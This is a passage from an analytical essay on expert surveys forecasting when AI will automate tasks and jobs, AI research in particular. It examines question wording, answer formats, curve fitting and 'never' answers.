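Another chart in the journal paper sorts the milestones by how far their forecast dates moved between 2022 and 2023. AI researcher is between all jobs, which moved 48 years earlier, and all tasks, which moved 13 years earlier, so its date moved between 13 and 48 years earlier.

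| Round | 50% year for the job of AI researcher |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Between 2096 and 2140, depending on region |
| 2022 | 13 to 48 years later than in 2023 |
| 2023 | After 2050 and before 2116, perhaps around 2060 |
| 2024 | – |

By 2024, the forecast time until automation had fallen by a quarter for all tasks and by a fifth for all jobs. If it fell by a similar proportion for AI researchers, the forecasts would still put the automation of their job after that of all tasks.

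Grace and colleagues tested the all-tasks and all-jobs waits by leaving out the most extreme answers, and they ran the same test on the four named jobs.

| Milestone | Fall in the average wait, 2022 to 2023 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 years | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 years | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 years | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| All tasks | 12.5 years | 7.6 to 17.4 |
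| AI researcher | 21.8 years | 8.6 to 35.1 |

The forecast wait until the job of AI researcher is automated fell by about 22 years in a little over one year, far more than for the other named jobs. The interval for this drop runs from 9 to 35 years, so its direction is fairly certain but its size is not. The wider pool of venues in 2023 did not cause the drop, since authors from the two original conferences and from the newly added venues gave dates for this job that differed by only 0.4 years.

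Part of the reason is that distant dates have more room to move. But while respondents brought forward the automation of their own job by two decades in the year after ChatGPT's release, their average wait for one of the narrow tasks, proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, hardly changed between the two rounds (a difference of −0.1 years, with an interval of about 7 years either way).

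### Three pieces of research work

Three of the tasks that AI Impacts added in 2023 describe parts of an AI researcher's job. In each, the system receives an assignment and must complete it "without more input from humans".

| Task | What the system receives | What it must do | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a model | One sentence describing the task | "download and finetune an existing open source LLM" so that its score improves on a benchmark chosen in advance | 2028 or earlier |
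| Replicate a paper | A study from a leading machine learning conference | Repeat the study to "the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge" | 2035 |
| Run a study and write a paper | A machine learning question, stated in one sentence | Carry out research that helps to answer it, and produce "a paper of a quality that could be accepted" at a top conference | 2042 |

(An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. To fine-tune one is to train an existing model further on new examples. The ML Reproducibility Challenge is an event at which people try to reproduce published results.)

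The dates come from the preprint by Grace and colleagues, which gives waits of 12 years for replicating a paper and 19 years for producing a new one. It lists fine-tuning among the milestones with at least an even chance of being reached by 2028. The order makes sense because someone who fine-tunes a model follows a known procedure and can measure success with a score. Someone who replicates a paper has to fill in whatever the original authors left out, but knows what result to expect. Someone doing a new study has to work out the method without knowing the result in advance.

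All three dates also fall before the all-tasks date of 2047, which is consistent because "every task" includes these three. The date for the job is the one that doesn't fit. Respondents expect a machine that can write an acceptable conference paper at least eight years before one that can replace the person who writes such papers, and the gap is closer to twenty years if the reading of the chart is about right.

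The preprint lists six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years to automate. Five are research tasks: replicating a machine learning paper, writing one, proving publishable theorems, solving a famous open problem, and finding the equations that govern a virtual world. The sixth is wiring a house. So respondents think research in general is hard to automate, whether or not it is their own.

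In all three machine learning tasks, somebody else has chosen the problem. Researchers put a good deal of effort into deciding which question deserves a year of work, which might explain why respondents expect the job to be automated so much later than the tasks. The theorem-proving task gives some idea of how much this matters, because the system must come up with the theorems as well as the proofs. Respondents gave that task 22 years, only three more than they gave the machine learning paper. The fields differ, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that choosing problems adds decades.

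### Two standards of feasibility

AI Impacts also uses different standards for tasks and jobs. A narrow task counts as feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. The system doesn't have to exist yet, and there is no limit on what it may cost to run. For a job, machines must do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

Question wording can make the forecast date for the job later than the date for the task, even if the work is the same. The task question allows time to build the system, which brings its date forward by up to a year. It also sets a lower standard of quality, because a paper that a conference could accept may be no better than an ordinary author's.

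Cost could matter more. Suppose the first system able to write an acceptable paper costs 30 times as much as a human team, and its cost then halves every year. The two costs are equal once 30 · 2^(−*t*) = 1, which gives *t* = log₂ 30, or about five years. If the cost halves only every three years, it takes about 15 years. These figures are invented, but they show that respondents who expect early systems to be expensive and to get cheaper slowly could forecast the paper for 2042 and the job for around 2060 without contradicting themselves.

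However, the different standards cannot explain why the job is forecast to be automated later than all tasks. The all-tasks milestone also requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, including every task in AI research.

### Who holds the inconsistent view

Nobody in the 2023 survey forecast both when machines will be able to do all tasks and when they will be able to do the job of AI researcher, so the survey doesn't show that any individual believes machines will master every task before AI research. The inconsistency is between the forecasts of two randomly chosen groups.

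Some people probably dated both the paper-writing task and the job. Each task drew about 250 estimates and each respondent received four of the 39 tasks, so around 2,400 people, most of the sample, dated tasks. If AI Impacts assigned the tasks independently of the job questions, about one in ten of the 774 people in the all-jobs group, or some 70 to 80 people, also dated the paper-writing task. Grace and colleagues have released the anonymised answers, so anyone could check how much time these respondents expect between the automation of the task and the automation of the job. That would give a better estimate of the gap than subtracting one group's date from another's.

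The same people forecast when AI researchers and all jobs would be automated, so the odd result from 2016 may reflect contradictions within individuals. If every respondent who studied in Asia had given AI researchers at least as high a probability of automation as all jobs in every year, the average curves could not have put all jobs first. But only 97 people in the whole 2016 survey answered the all-jobs question, which suggests around 30 who studied in Asia. The order could also have come from a few of them answering only one of the two questions, or from the curve fitting, since a fitted curve can differ from the answers behind it by a few years.

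In 2023 respondents expected AI researchers to be automated well before all jobs, which is the right order, but thezvi objects to the length of the gap. If machines do AI research better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to work on whatever still prevents the remaining jobs from being automated, and thezvi finds it hard to believe that this takes two generations. In thezvi's view, respondents were not thinking very hard about what such a world would be like. The long gap is still logically consistent, because a respondent could believe that some jobs depend on cheap and dexterous robots, or on experience that machines can only gather slowly in the physical world, and that faster AI research would help little with either.

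### Why their own job comes so late

Researchers may overestimate how hard their own profession is to automate. Among the occupations that respondents expected to be automated last, "Computer and Mathematical" was the most common category, followed by the sciences. Together they make up just over half of the 312 answers in the five largest categories. People who work with computers and mathematics seem to believe that such work will be the hardest to automate.

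The 91 answers in the largest category come from only about one in eight of the 774 people in the all-jobs group. The category comes from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, and also contains programmers, statisticians and mathematicians, so not all of the 91 answers meant AI researchers. The respondents had also filled in a row for "AI researcher" just before the question, which would have brought that kind of job to mind.

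Self-regard also explains the task forecasts poorly. A researcher who wanted to protect the standing of the field would presumably give a late date for machines writing conference papers, since the field rewards these. Respondents put that task in 2042, three years before proving publishable mathematical theorems and eight years before solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Researchers could still take pride in the profession as a whole and not in its products, but that explanation is difficult to test.

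Inside knowledge of the job would produce a similar pattern, with more justification. AI researchers know that their work includes judging whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, abandoning projects, training students and persuading colleagues. They know surgery mainly from the outside, where it can look like a series of operations. People who know a job well can list more of its parts, each of which a machine may fail at. This explains how the same respondents could give fairly early dates for research tasks and a late date for research as a job.

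If this is right, the forecasts for other jobs are probably too early, because respondents overlooked much of what surgeons and salespeople do. The date for all tasks may be too early for the same reason. But inside knowledge cannot justify both that date and the date for the job of AI researcher, because "every task" includes every part of that job.

Respondents also seem to have found the question difficult. They skipped the AI-researcher row in the fixed-probabilities format more often than any other question, with 90.3% answering it compared with the usual 96%. If about half of the all-jobs group received this format, about 40 people left the row empty, whereas about 16 would have skipped an ordinary question.

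Some respondents may have skipped AI researcher because they were tired, since it was the last row of a grid that asked for twelve numbers. But more people answered the later question about all jobs, so tiredness is unlikely to be the whole reason. Others may have been unsure what they were supposed to date, or may have thought the job would never be automatable and found no suitable number to enter. The missing answers don't change the forecast much. Even if everyone who skipped would have answered "never", the curve for this format would cross 50% where it now reaches about 55%, which would probably delay the forecast by years, not decades.

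The large swing between 2022 and 2023 is also consistent with vagueness. When a question doesn't specify what has to happen, a year of exciting news can move respondents' answers a long way. The forecast for the theorem-proving task, whose wording specifies what the machine must produce and where it must be publishable, hardly moved. But vagueness alone should make some answers earlier and others later. It would make the overall forecast late only if most respondents interpreted the job broadly, as their inside knowledge would lead them to do.

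The most plausible explanation combines knowledge of the job with self-regard. Respondents know how much their job involves, and the question leaves them free to include all of it. Self-regard may also contribute, but the survey cannot separate it from knowledge because none of the other three jobs in the grid is a research job. Adding chemist or historian to the list would help, as would asking chemists and historians when they expect the job of AI researcher to be automated. If AI researchers gave a similarly late date for chemists, their answer would reflect a view about research rather than about themselves.

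### The research tasks in 2026

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the paper-writing task. They gave research questions from unpublished NeurIPS papers to agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

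Two cases is a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question themselves may be stricter than conference reviewers, or strict about different things. The test also doesn't show that the task is infeasible in the survey's sense, since a lab might be able to build a more suitable system within a year. Still, the agents got much further than one would expect for a milestone that respondents in 2023 placed in 2042.

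The result is more encouraging for replication. Someone repeating a published study already has the question, the method and the expected outcome, so most of the remaining work is engineering. The agents completed the engineering for two new questions, but that is not the same as meeting the standards of the Reproducibility Challenge.

None of this amounts to automating the job, and the original authors' verdict suggests one reason. The agents could do the work that leads to a result but did not produce results that experienced researchers would endorse. Even a system that reliably wrote acceptable papers would meet only the task milestone. Judging whether it also met the job milestone would require knowing its cost, which researchers it must outperform and which of their duties count. Of these, only the cost could be measured by experiment without first settling what the question means.

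## Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts also varies what respondents write down. A random half name years (the fixed-probabilities format), and the other half name probabilities (the fixed-years format). To reduce confusion, each respondent keeps one format for the whole survey. Both halves read the same definition of the event, so a difference between their answers has to be a framing effect. The comparison between "all tasks" and "all jobs" is less clear, because one can argue about whether they are the same event.

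In the AI Impacts questionnaire, people who name years read "How many years until you expect: a 10% probability of HLMI existing?" and then answer the same question for 50% and 90%. People who name probabilities read "How likely is it that HLMI exists: in 10 years?" and then answer for 20 and 40 years. (The 40, instead of the usual 50, is the old mistake.)

### A gap of 17 years

In 2023, the 875 people who named years collectively gave a 50% chance of reaching the all-tasks milestone within 17 years, by 2040. The 837 who named probabilities collectively gave a 50% chance of reaching it within 34 years, by 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

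| Round | People who named years | People who named probabilities | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 years | 46 years | 37 years |
| 2023 | 17 years | 34 years | 24 years |

The split for 2022 comes from Grace (2022), and the other figures from Grace and colleagues. The combined wait is a little shorter than the plain average of 17 and 34 because the analysts average the curves and not the dates. If both groups had exponential curves, the average curve would reach one half when

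2^(−*t*/17) + 2^(−*t*/34) = 1

which gives *t* ≈ 23.6 years, very close to the published 24.

The two groups' forecasts were 17 years apart in both rounds. The predicted wait fell by 12 years in each group between 2022 and 2023, which made the forecast date about 11 years earlier because the second survey took place a year later. The format therefore affected the date but not the size of the change. Either format can show whether researchers have changed their minds, as long as the same one is used in both years.

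The 2016 results differ in the same direction. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent who named years gave the all-tasks milestone a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent who named probabilities gave it a 30% chance over the same period. The mistaken date allows this direct comparison. In the 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the medians are again 50% and 30%, but for 20 years ahead.

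AI Impacts also found the effect outside AI research, in earlier tests on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The format also matters when comparing surveys. Earlier surveys had generally asked for years, so in 2016 AI Impacts compared them with only the half of its own respondents who had also been asked for years.

### The split for AI researchers

For the job of AI researcher, the difference between the formats is much larger. The table gives the median answers from 2016.

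| Milestone | Years until 10%, 50%, 90% | Probability within 10, 20, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5, 13.5, 20 | 30%, 60%, 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10, 30, 50 | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| AI researcher | 25, 50, 100 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| All jobs | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% |

The median respondent who named years gave the automation of AI researchers a 50% chance within 50 years, while the median respondent who named probabilities gave it 10%. For truck drivers, the two groups agreed on 50% within ten years and differed only moderately after that. The effect of the wording seems to be larger for more distant milestones, and respondents put the automation of AI researchers further away than that of any other named occupation.

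Neither Grace and colleagues nor Adamczewski reports the 2023 forecasts for AI researchers separately by question format, though the split could be calculated from the public, anonymised answers. For 2022, AI Impacts initially published job forecasts only from people who had named probabilities, noting that it had not yet combined the two formats. Any date for AI researchers taken from those results therefore came from the format that produces later dates.

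### Curves that run past the last question

Respondents who are asked for the probability of automated AI research by given years do not state the year when that probability reaches 50%. Analysts estimate that year from a curve fitted to the answers, and how reliable the estimate is depends on how far into the future the questions extend.

The fitted estimate for all tasks in 2023 is fairly reliable. Adamczewski reports average answers of 18.3% for 10 years, 34.7% for 20 and 54.6% for 40. A straight line between the last two averages reaches 50% at about 35 years, compared with 34 from the fitted curves. So the curve fitting did not produce the gap between the formats for this milestone.

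Estimating the 50% date from a fitted curve is much less safe for the job of AI researcher. Suppose someone gave the 2016 median answers of 0%, 1% and 10%. A gamma curve with a shape *k* of about 3 fits all three almost perfectly and reaches 50% after roughly 121 years, more than twice as far ahead as the last date in the question. Two other standard families of curves fit equally well but reach 50% at quite different times.

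| Curve through 1% at 20 years and 10% at 50 years | Reaches 50% after |
|---|---|
| Weibull | about 104 years |
| Gamma | about 121 years |
| Log-normal | about 154 years |

The respondent's answers give no reason to prefer one curve over another. With the gamma curve, the median probabilities imply that AI researchers will be automated in about 2137, while the median answer in years implies 2066. The analysts fit each person's answers separately, so these dates are not the survey's own results, but they show how a single question can produce dates about 70 years apart.

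The joint forecast depends less on the choice of curve than this example suggests. Adamczewski tried several families of curves on the 2023 answers, and none changed the joint forecast dramatically. One reason is that a respondent adds little probability to the next few decades whether their 50% year is 104 or 154 years away.

In 2023, the people who named probabilities gave an average chance of only 24.7% that all jobs would be automated within 50 years. Their half of the published estimate of 2116 therefore also depends on how the curves are extended beyond the last answer.

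### Why probabilities give later dates

Reluctance to give extreme probabilities does not seem to explain why people forecast distant milestones later when they name probabilities than when they name years. Someone who is nearly certain that a milestone will come within ten years might cautiously write 70%, which makes the forecast later. But the same caution should raise very low probabilities and so make forecasts for distant milestones earlier. Respondents instead seem quite willing to write 0%. People who named years gave AI researchers a 10% chance of being automatable within 25 years, whereas the median answer from people who named probabilities was 1% for 20 years and 0% for 10.

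The dates in the question could also act as anchors, starting points from which people adjust too little. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may assume that these cover the reasonable range and spread the probability across them. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case of sensitivity to question wording from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events. In ESPAI, anchoring would explain later dates for milestones that people expect soon, because the earliest date offered is ten years away. But it should also produce earlier dates for distant milestones, and the dates for automating AI researchers' work were later.

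People who name years have their own anchors, which are round numbers. In the 2016 survey, the median wait until AI had a 50% chance of doing a task was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 narrow tasks. These included working out the physical laws of a virtual world, writing pop songs, assembling Lego and winning a running race. The tasks have little in common, but "ten years" is a natural way to say "fairly soon" about any of them. If people use round numbers this way, some of the early dates reflect a habit of speech more than a calculation.

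The wording may matter more than either kind of anchor. People who are asked when the probability will reach 50% have to accept, at least for the moment, that it will, and then look for a plausible date. If they are instead asked how likely the milestone is within 20 years, they can start from the present and consider what would have to change. The more that would have to change, the lower their answer, so the effect should be largest for distant and demanding milestones. This explanation fits the 2016 table better than the others, though nobody appears to have tested it on these respondents.

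Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 that people who name values for given probabilities tend to give ranges that are too narrow, while people who judge the odds of given values err towards caution. In the all-tasks answers from 2023, people who named years put 10% at 5 years and 50% at 20, while people who named probabilities put 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40. These answers don't look like a simple case of the 1974 pattern, because naming probabilities doubled both waits without making the distribution relatively wider.

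### Inconsistent answers

Before fitting curves, the analysts remove contradictory answers. The probability that a milestone has been reached by a certain date cannot fall as the date moves later, but in 2023 some respondents gave falling probabilities. Grace and colleagues count 206 such people and 555 discarded answers in one appendix passage but 196 people in another, and they don't explain the small difference.

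A likely cause is that some people who named probabilities treated the three dates as separate periods. Suppose a respondent expects a 20% chance of the milestone in the first ten years, 30% in the next ten and 50% in the thirty years after that. The correct cumulative answers are 20%, 50% and 100%. If the respondent writes 20%, 30% and 50% instead, the analysts record a 50% chance within 50 years, although the respondent expected a 50% chance within 20 years.

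Grace and colleagues looked for this mistake and discarded a further 117 answers whose probabilities added up to 100%, but only from people who had also given falling probabilities elsewhere. The respondent in the example, whose numbers rise, would pass both checks if all of their other answers rose too. Undetected mistakes therefore tend to make the fixed-years forecasts later. The team discarded under 4% of the 17,793 answers it checked, so undetected mistakes would have to be far more common than detected ones to explain a doubling of the wait.

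The team also dropped 568 incomplete answers and about a hundred with no usable number. It interpreted the rest generously, for example by reading "2033" as "in ten years".

### People who answer "never"

Dropping "never" answers would remove the most sceptical respondents and make the forecast too early, so the analysts replaced them with a number of years. In 2022 they used the longest wait that any other respondent gave, and in 2023 they used 100 million years. Grace and colleagues report that the exact size of the 2023 number makes no difference. This is to be expected, because an answer of 100 million or a billion years adds practically nothing to the joint probability in this century or the next.

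Whether to include these people at all can matter a great deal. Suppose 80% of respondents share an exponential curve that reaches 50% after 50 years, and the other 20% say never. The joint forecast is then

*F̄*(*t*) = 0.8 · (1 − 2^(−*t*/50))

The joint forecast reaches one half when 2^(−*t*/50) = 0.375, which gives *t* = 50 · log₂(1/0.375), or about 71 years. One fifth of the respondents make the joint date 21 years later, although the other four fifths have not changed their views. The joint forecast never rises above 80%.

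Few people wrote "never", judging by the averages that Adamczewski prints. In the all-jobs group, the average wait until a 50% chance was 784,000 years, which must come almost entirely from "never" answers coded as 100 million years. About half of the 774 people in that group named years, so three such answers would be enough to produce that average. The average for a 90% chance implies about four. If 1% of respondents say never, the date in the example moves from 50 years away to less than 51, so explicit "never" answers can't explain much of the gap between tasks and jobs either.

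Sceptics are harder to identify among the people who named probabilities, because they write 0%. At least 15% of them gave the all-jobs milestone a 0% chance within 50 years. Someone who writes 0% for all three dates may expect the milestone in 60 years or never, and any curve that stays flat until year 50 fits both views. The point where the curve rises depends on the fitting program, not the respondent's answers.

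### What the 2024 reanalysis changed

AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers in December 2024, along with open-source code that lets anyone repeat it. He made four changes.

He replaced the gamma curves, which fitted some respondents' answers badly, with flexible ones that pass through all three of a respondent's points. In one example, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The old method measured errors as differences in probability, so it treated 90% and 99.98% as fairly close, although the odds differ by a factor of 777. Correcting the poor fits hardly changed the joint forecast, since most of the original fits were acceptable.

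Taking the median of the respondents' curves instead of their mean had a large effect. In the example where 20% of respondents say never, the median curve is the one the other 80% share, which reaches one half after 50 years. The mean curve takes 71 years because the sceptical 20% pull it down. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether taken across probabilities or across years.

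He also merged the answers about tasks and jobs with equal weight. People had been quoting the all-tasks forecast and leaving out the all-jobs one. Of 20 articles that cited the survey, six gave only the all-tasks date, one gave both dates and 13 gave neither.

| 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, earlier method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All jobs, earlier method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
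| Both merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the earlier method gives 2110 for all jobs, six years before the published date.)

The merged forecast reaches 80% earlier than either of the other two forecasts, which shows how little weight sceptics have in the median. A single date, 2073, is harder to choose selectively, but respondents weren't asked the question it answers, and it isn't specific to AI researchers.

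The last change was to show how far respondents disagree. Earlier charts shaded the uncertainty about the average, but Adamczewski shades the range that contains the middle half of the individual curves. For 2048, that range runs from a 1% to a 60% chance. Some of this disagreement comes from the question formats, as he acknowledges in a footnote. He also allows there that one could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". For the job of retail salesperson, the median answer among people who named probabilities was a 50% chance by 2043. Among people who named years, about 85% put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier.

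The reanalysis still pools the two formats. Adamczewski points out that people who object to merging tasks and jobs should, to be consistent, also object to pooling the formats.

### Which format is more accurate

Grace and colleagues do not say which format is more accurate. In experiments on other subjects, Ali Abbas, David Budescu and colleagues found in 2008 that naming a probability for a fixed value had a small but consistent advantage over naming a value for a fixed probability, in both accuracy and internal consistency. Forecasting a technology decades ahead is a different kind of problem, so this is only a weak reason to prefer the later dates.

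The better test is to compare the forecasts with what happened. At least one person has tried this for the survey as a whole, since AI Impacts' page on the 2016 round lists a link from a post called "Scoring forecasts from the 2016 'Expert Survey on Progress in AI'". Comparing the formats requires scoring the two groups of respondents separately. This became easier in the middle of 2026, when the ten-year date in the 2016 questions passed. For 24 of the 32 narrow tasks, one of the median answers in years was exactly ten, so the two groups' forecasts for 2026 can be compared without fitting a curve.

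| Task | Chance by 2026, from people who named years | Chance by 2026, from people who named probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answer easily googled factual questions better than an expert | 90% | 50% |
| Provide phone banking as well as human operators | 90% | 40% |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 90% | 55% |
| Write simple, readable sorting code in Python | 50% | 50% |
| Imitate a particular artist's new song | 50% | 60% |
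| Write a bestselling novel or story | 10% | 1% |

People who named probabilities were more sceptical than people who named years about 15 of the 24 narrow tasks, equally sceptical about five, and less sceptical about four.

The Brier score, a standard measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If machines could answer the factual questions by 2026, which seems hard to dispute, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. For a task machines still could not do, 90% would score 0.81 and 50% would still score 0.25. Over a set of tasks with these two forecasts, the people who said 90% get a better score only if more than 70% of the tasks became feasible in time.

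Scoring only the milestones that machines have reached favours whichever format gives earlier dates, however overconfident its forecasts are. A fair test also has to include milestones that machines have not reached. Those are difficult to judge, because a narrow task can count as feasible even if no lab has tried it. For example, someone would have to decide whether a lab could have trained a Go program to beat the best players using only as many games as a human plays in a lifetime.

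Researchers' forecasts in later rounds offer a rough substitute. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, and respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of them. This suggests that the 2016 forecasts for narrow tasks were too early, which counts slightly against naming years. But the all-tasks date moved earlier over the same period, which counts slightly in favor.

Outcomes so far don't show which format produced more accurate forecasts about AI researchers. Respondents who named years and those who named probabilities both thought machines were very unlikely to take over the whole job by 2026, and machines had not done so. The next date in the 2016 question is 2036, and the median respondent who named probabilities gave a 1% chance that machines would take over the whole job by then.

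## Every task, 99% of tasks or 90% of tasks

In the all-tasks and all-jobs questions, a single task that machines cannot do is enough to delay the milestone. Two older surveys set lower thresholds. A 2018 survey asked about 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people do for pay, and a 2019 survey asked most of its respondents about more than 90% of tasks instead of every task. Both took place before ChatGPT's release, and ESPAI's all-tasks date moved 14 years earlier between its 2016 and 2023 rounds, so the two surveys' dates are too old to use as current forecasts. The surveys are still useful as experiments in wording.

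### The same people, three shares

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) approached random attendees at three conferences in the summer of 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI*. ICML and IJCAI were large general meetings, and HLAI was for people working on human-level AI. Of the 203 people who responded, 164 finished the survey.

The team defined human tasks as "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do". Respondents estimated when it would be feasible for AI systems, taken together, to do a given percentage of these tasks "at or above the level of a typical human". In two further questions, one broadly capable system had to do the work, rather than a collection of specialised ones. All respondents gave their answers as years, and the questionnaire did not use labels such as "human-level AI".

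| Share of human tasks | Done by | Median years until 10%, 50%, 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Several systems | 5, 10, 28.5 |
| 90% | Several systems | 10, 25, 50 |
| 90% | One system | 15, 32.5, 60 |
| 99% | Several systems | 25, 50, 99 |
| 99% | One system | 30, 50, 100 |

The median respondent gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of tasks within 25 years (2043) and 99% of tasks within 50 years (2068). The same people answered both questions, so a difference between groups cannot explain the gap. The order of the questions may have widened it, because respondents saw the percentages rise from one page to the next and could tell that their dates should get later.

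In another question, respondents estimated what share of tasks machines could do at given dates. The median answers were 21.5% for 2018, 40% for 2023 and 60% for 2028, a rise of almost four percentage points a year. At that pace, machines would reach 99% around 2038. Respondents put the 99% mark 30 years later than that, so they must have expected progress to slow sharply towards the end.

The survey may even understate the gap. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the calculations. Fifteen people gave such an answer for 99% of tasks, but only six did for 90%, so more of the longest forecasts were excluded from the 99% question. This probably explains why the mean wait for a 90% probability was longer for 90% of tasks (184 years) than for 99% (175 years), even though 99% of tasks cannot be automated before 90% are. The medians are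 less sensitive to a few missing answers.

Requiring one system instead of several delayed the median date for 90% of tasks by 7.5 years and did not change it for 99%. The forecasts depended more on who answered. The journal version, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), reports a median of 15 years for 90% of tasks among HLAI conference attendees. In the preprint's statistical model, attending that conference was associated with forecast waits about half as long for both 90% and 99%, a difference about as large as the effect of changing the share of tasks.

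The journal abstract gives a 10% chance of automating 99% of tasks within 15 years, but the preprint's table gives 25 years for that and 15 years for a 10% chance of one system doing 90% of tasks. The dates for a 50% chance are the same in both versions.

### Why the last few tasks matter so much

Someone who takes "every task" literally has to find the hardest task they can think of and date that one. With 90%, they can leave out the hardest tenth. Suppose AI research consisted of ten tasks, and machines became able to do them in these invented years:

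| | Research task | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean the data | 2025 |
| 2 | Write the code | 2026 |
| 3 | Run the experiments | 2027 |
| 4 | Summarise earlier work | 2028 |
| 5 | Draft the paper | 2029 |
| 6 | Interpret the results | 2031 |
| 7 | Design the experiments | 2033 |
| 8 | Tell a discovery from a bug | 2036 |
| 9 | Choose a question worth a year of work | 2040 |
| 10 | Notice that the whole field is measuring the wrong thing | 2060 |

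In a hypothetical field with ten tasks, machines can do nine in 2040 and all ten in 2060. If the tenth task took until 2100 instead, the date for all tasks would be 40 years later, but the date for 90% of tasks would still be 2040. So two researchers who disagree only about the last task can give the same date for 90% of tasks and very different dates for all of them.

A simple model shows how the delay grows with longer lists. Assume that each year machines master the same fraction of the tasks they still cannot do. If they reach 90% after 25 years, they reach a share *s* after

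*t*(*s*) = 25 · log₁₀[1 / (1 − *s*)] years

This gives 50 years for 99%, the same as the median in the 2018 survey, and 7.5 years for 50%, compared with 10 in the survey. The match at 99% could be a coincidence, since 25 and 50 are both round numbers. But in the model, going from 90% to 99% can take as long as reaching 90%, because machines reduce the number of remaining tasks to a tenth in both periods.

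In this model, the date when every task is automated depends on how finely the work is divided. With 100 tasks, about one is left after 50 years. With 10,000 tasks, reaching that point takes 100 years. Unlike the tasks in the model, real tasks are not independent, and a single breakthrough might automate many of the remaining ones at once, which would shorten the wait.

### The 2019 survey

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, gave two definitions to two groups. A new sample of 289 authors from the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences estimated when machines would collectively be able to do "almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks) that are economically relevant", each "better than the median human paid to do that task in 2019". The relevant tasks were those in O*NET, excluding any that law or culture reserves for humans.

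The other group was 49 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. They received the 2016 definition again, which used the phrases "every task" and "better and more cheaply" and assumed that science would continue undisturbed.

In both groups, some people named years and others named probabilities. The new respondents who named probabilities gave them for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, while those in the recontacted group gave them for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, as in 2016. Each recontacted person also answered in the same format as they had then.

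| Group | Required share | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New respondents, 2019 | More than 90% | 2034 | 2060 | 2107 |
| Recontacted respondents, 2019 | Every task | 2042 | 2076 | 2134 |
| The same 49 people, 2016 | Every task | 2037 | 2062 | 2105 |
| All 2016 respondents | Every task | 2032 | 2058 | 2106 |

(The 2016 date is 2058 here instead of 2061 because Zhang and colleagues combined the curves differently, taking the median of each of the two numbers that define a gamma curve.)

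In 2019 the forecast date for every task was 16 years later than the date for more than 90% of tasks. This gap can't be attributed to the share of tasks alone, because the definitions were not randomly assigned. Among recontacted respondents, 14% had first degrees from Asia, compared with 39% of the new sample. Researchers with Asian degrees tend to give earlier dates, so this difference alone would produce a gap between the two groups' forecasts.

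The 2076 date is also fragile. The recontacted group's date moved 14 years later between 2016 and 2019, but the change was not statistically significant for the group as a whole. It came from the 22 people who gave probabilities, whose median estimate of the chance of reaching the milestone within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Among the 27 people who gave years, the median estimate of the time until a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40.

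The effect of the share disappears when the new respondents are compared with all the 2016 respondents. The new respondents had an easier milestone, yet their forecast was two years later. If opinion among researchers had not changed, the looser definition made no visible difference. If opinion had moved 14 years later, as it did in the recontacted group, a new sample asked about every task would have given about 2072, and the looser definition made the date about 12 years earlier. The survey does not show which of these happened.

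Even a clean difference in forecasts would not have isolated the effect of the share of tasks, because the 2019 definition also dropped the condition that machines be cheaper, set the standard at the median paid worker and fixed the list of tasks. Those three changes should make the date earlier, but the new wording also left out the assumption about undisturbed science, which should make it later. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), such changes make much of the 2019 data "not directly comparable" with its own.

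The answer format had a clearer effect than the definition. In the new sample, people who named years gave waits about 43% shorter than people who named probabilities. (The paper puts this at 57%, but a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale corresponds to 1 − e^(−0.57), which is 43%.)

### Comparing one survey with another

A looser requirement does not reliably produce an earlier date across surveys of different people. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) asked about "most human professions", the older wording that ESPAI's definition replaced. The median date was 2061 among 200 authors from AI conferences and 2065 among 101 robotics experts. The 2016 ESPAI asked about "every task", yet the median among people who named years was earlier, at 2057. AI Impacts had tightened the definition partly because it was concerned that people had taken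 the old one to mean "a relatively low level of performance", so the change should have made the date later.

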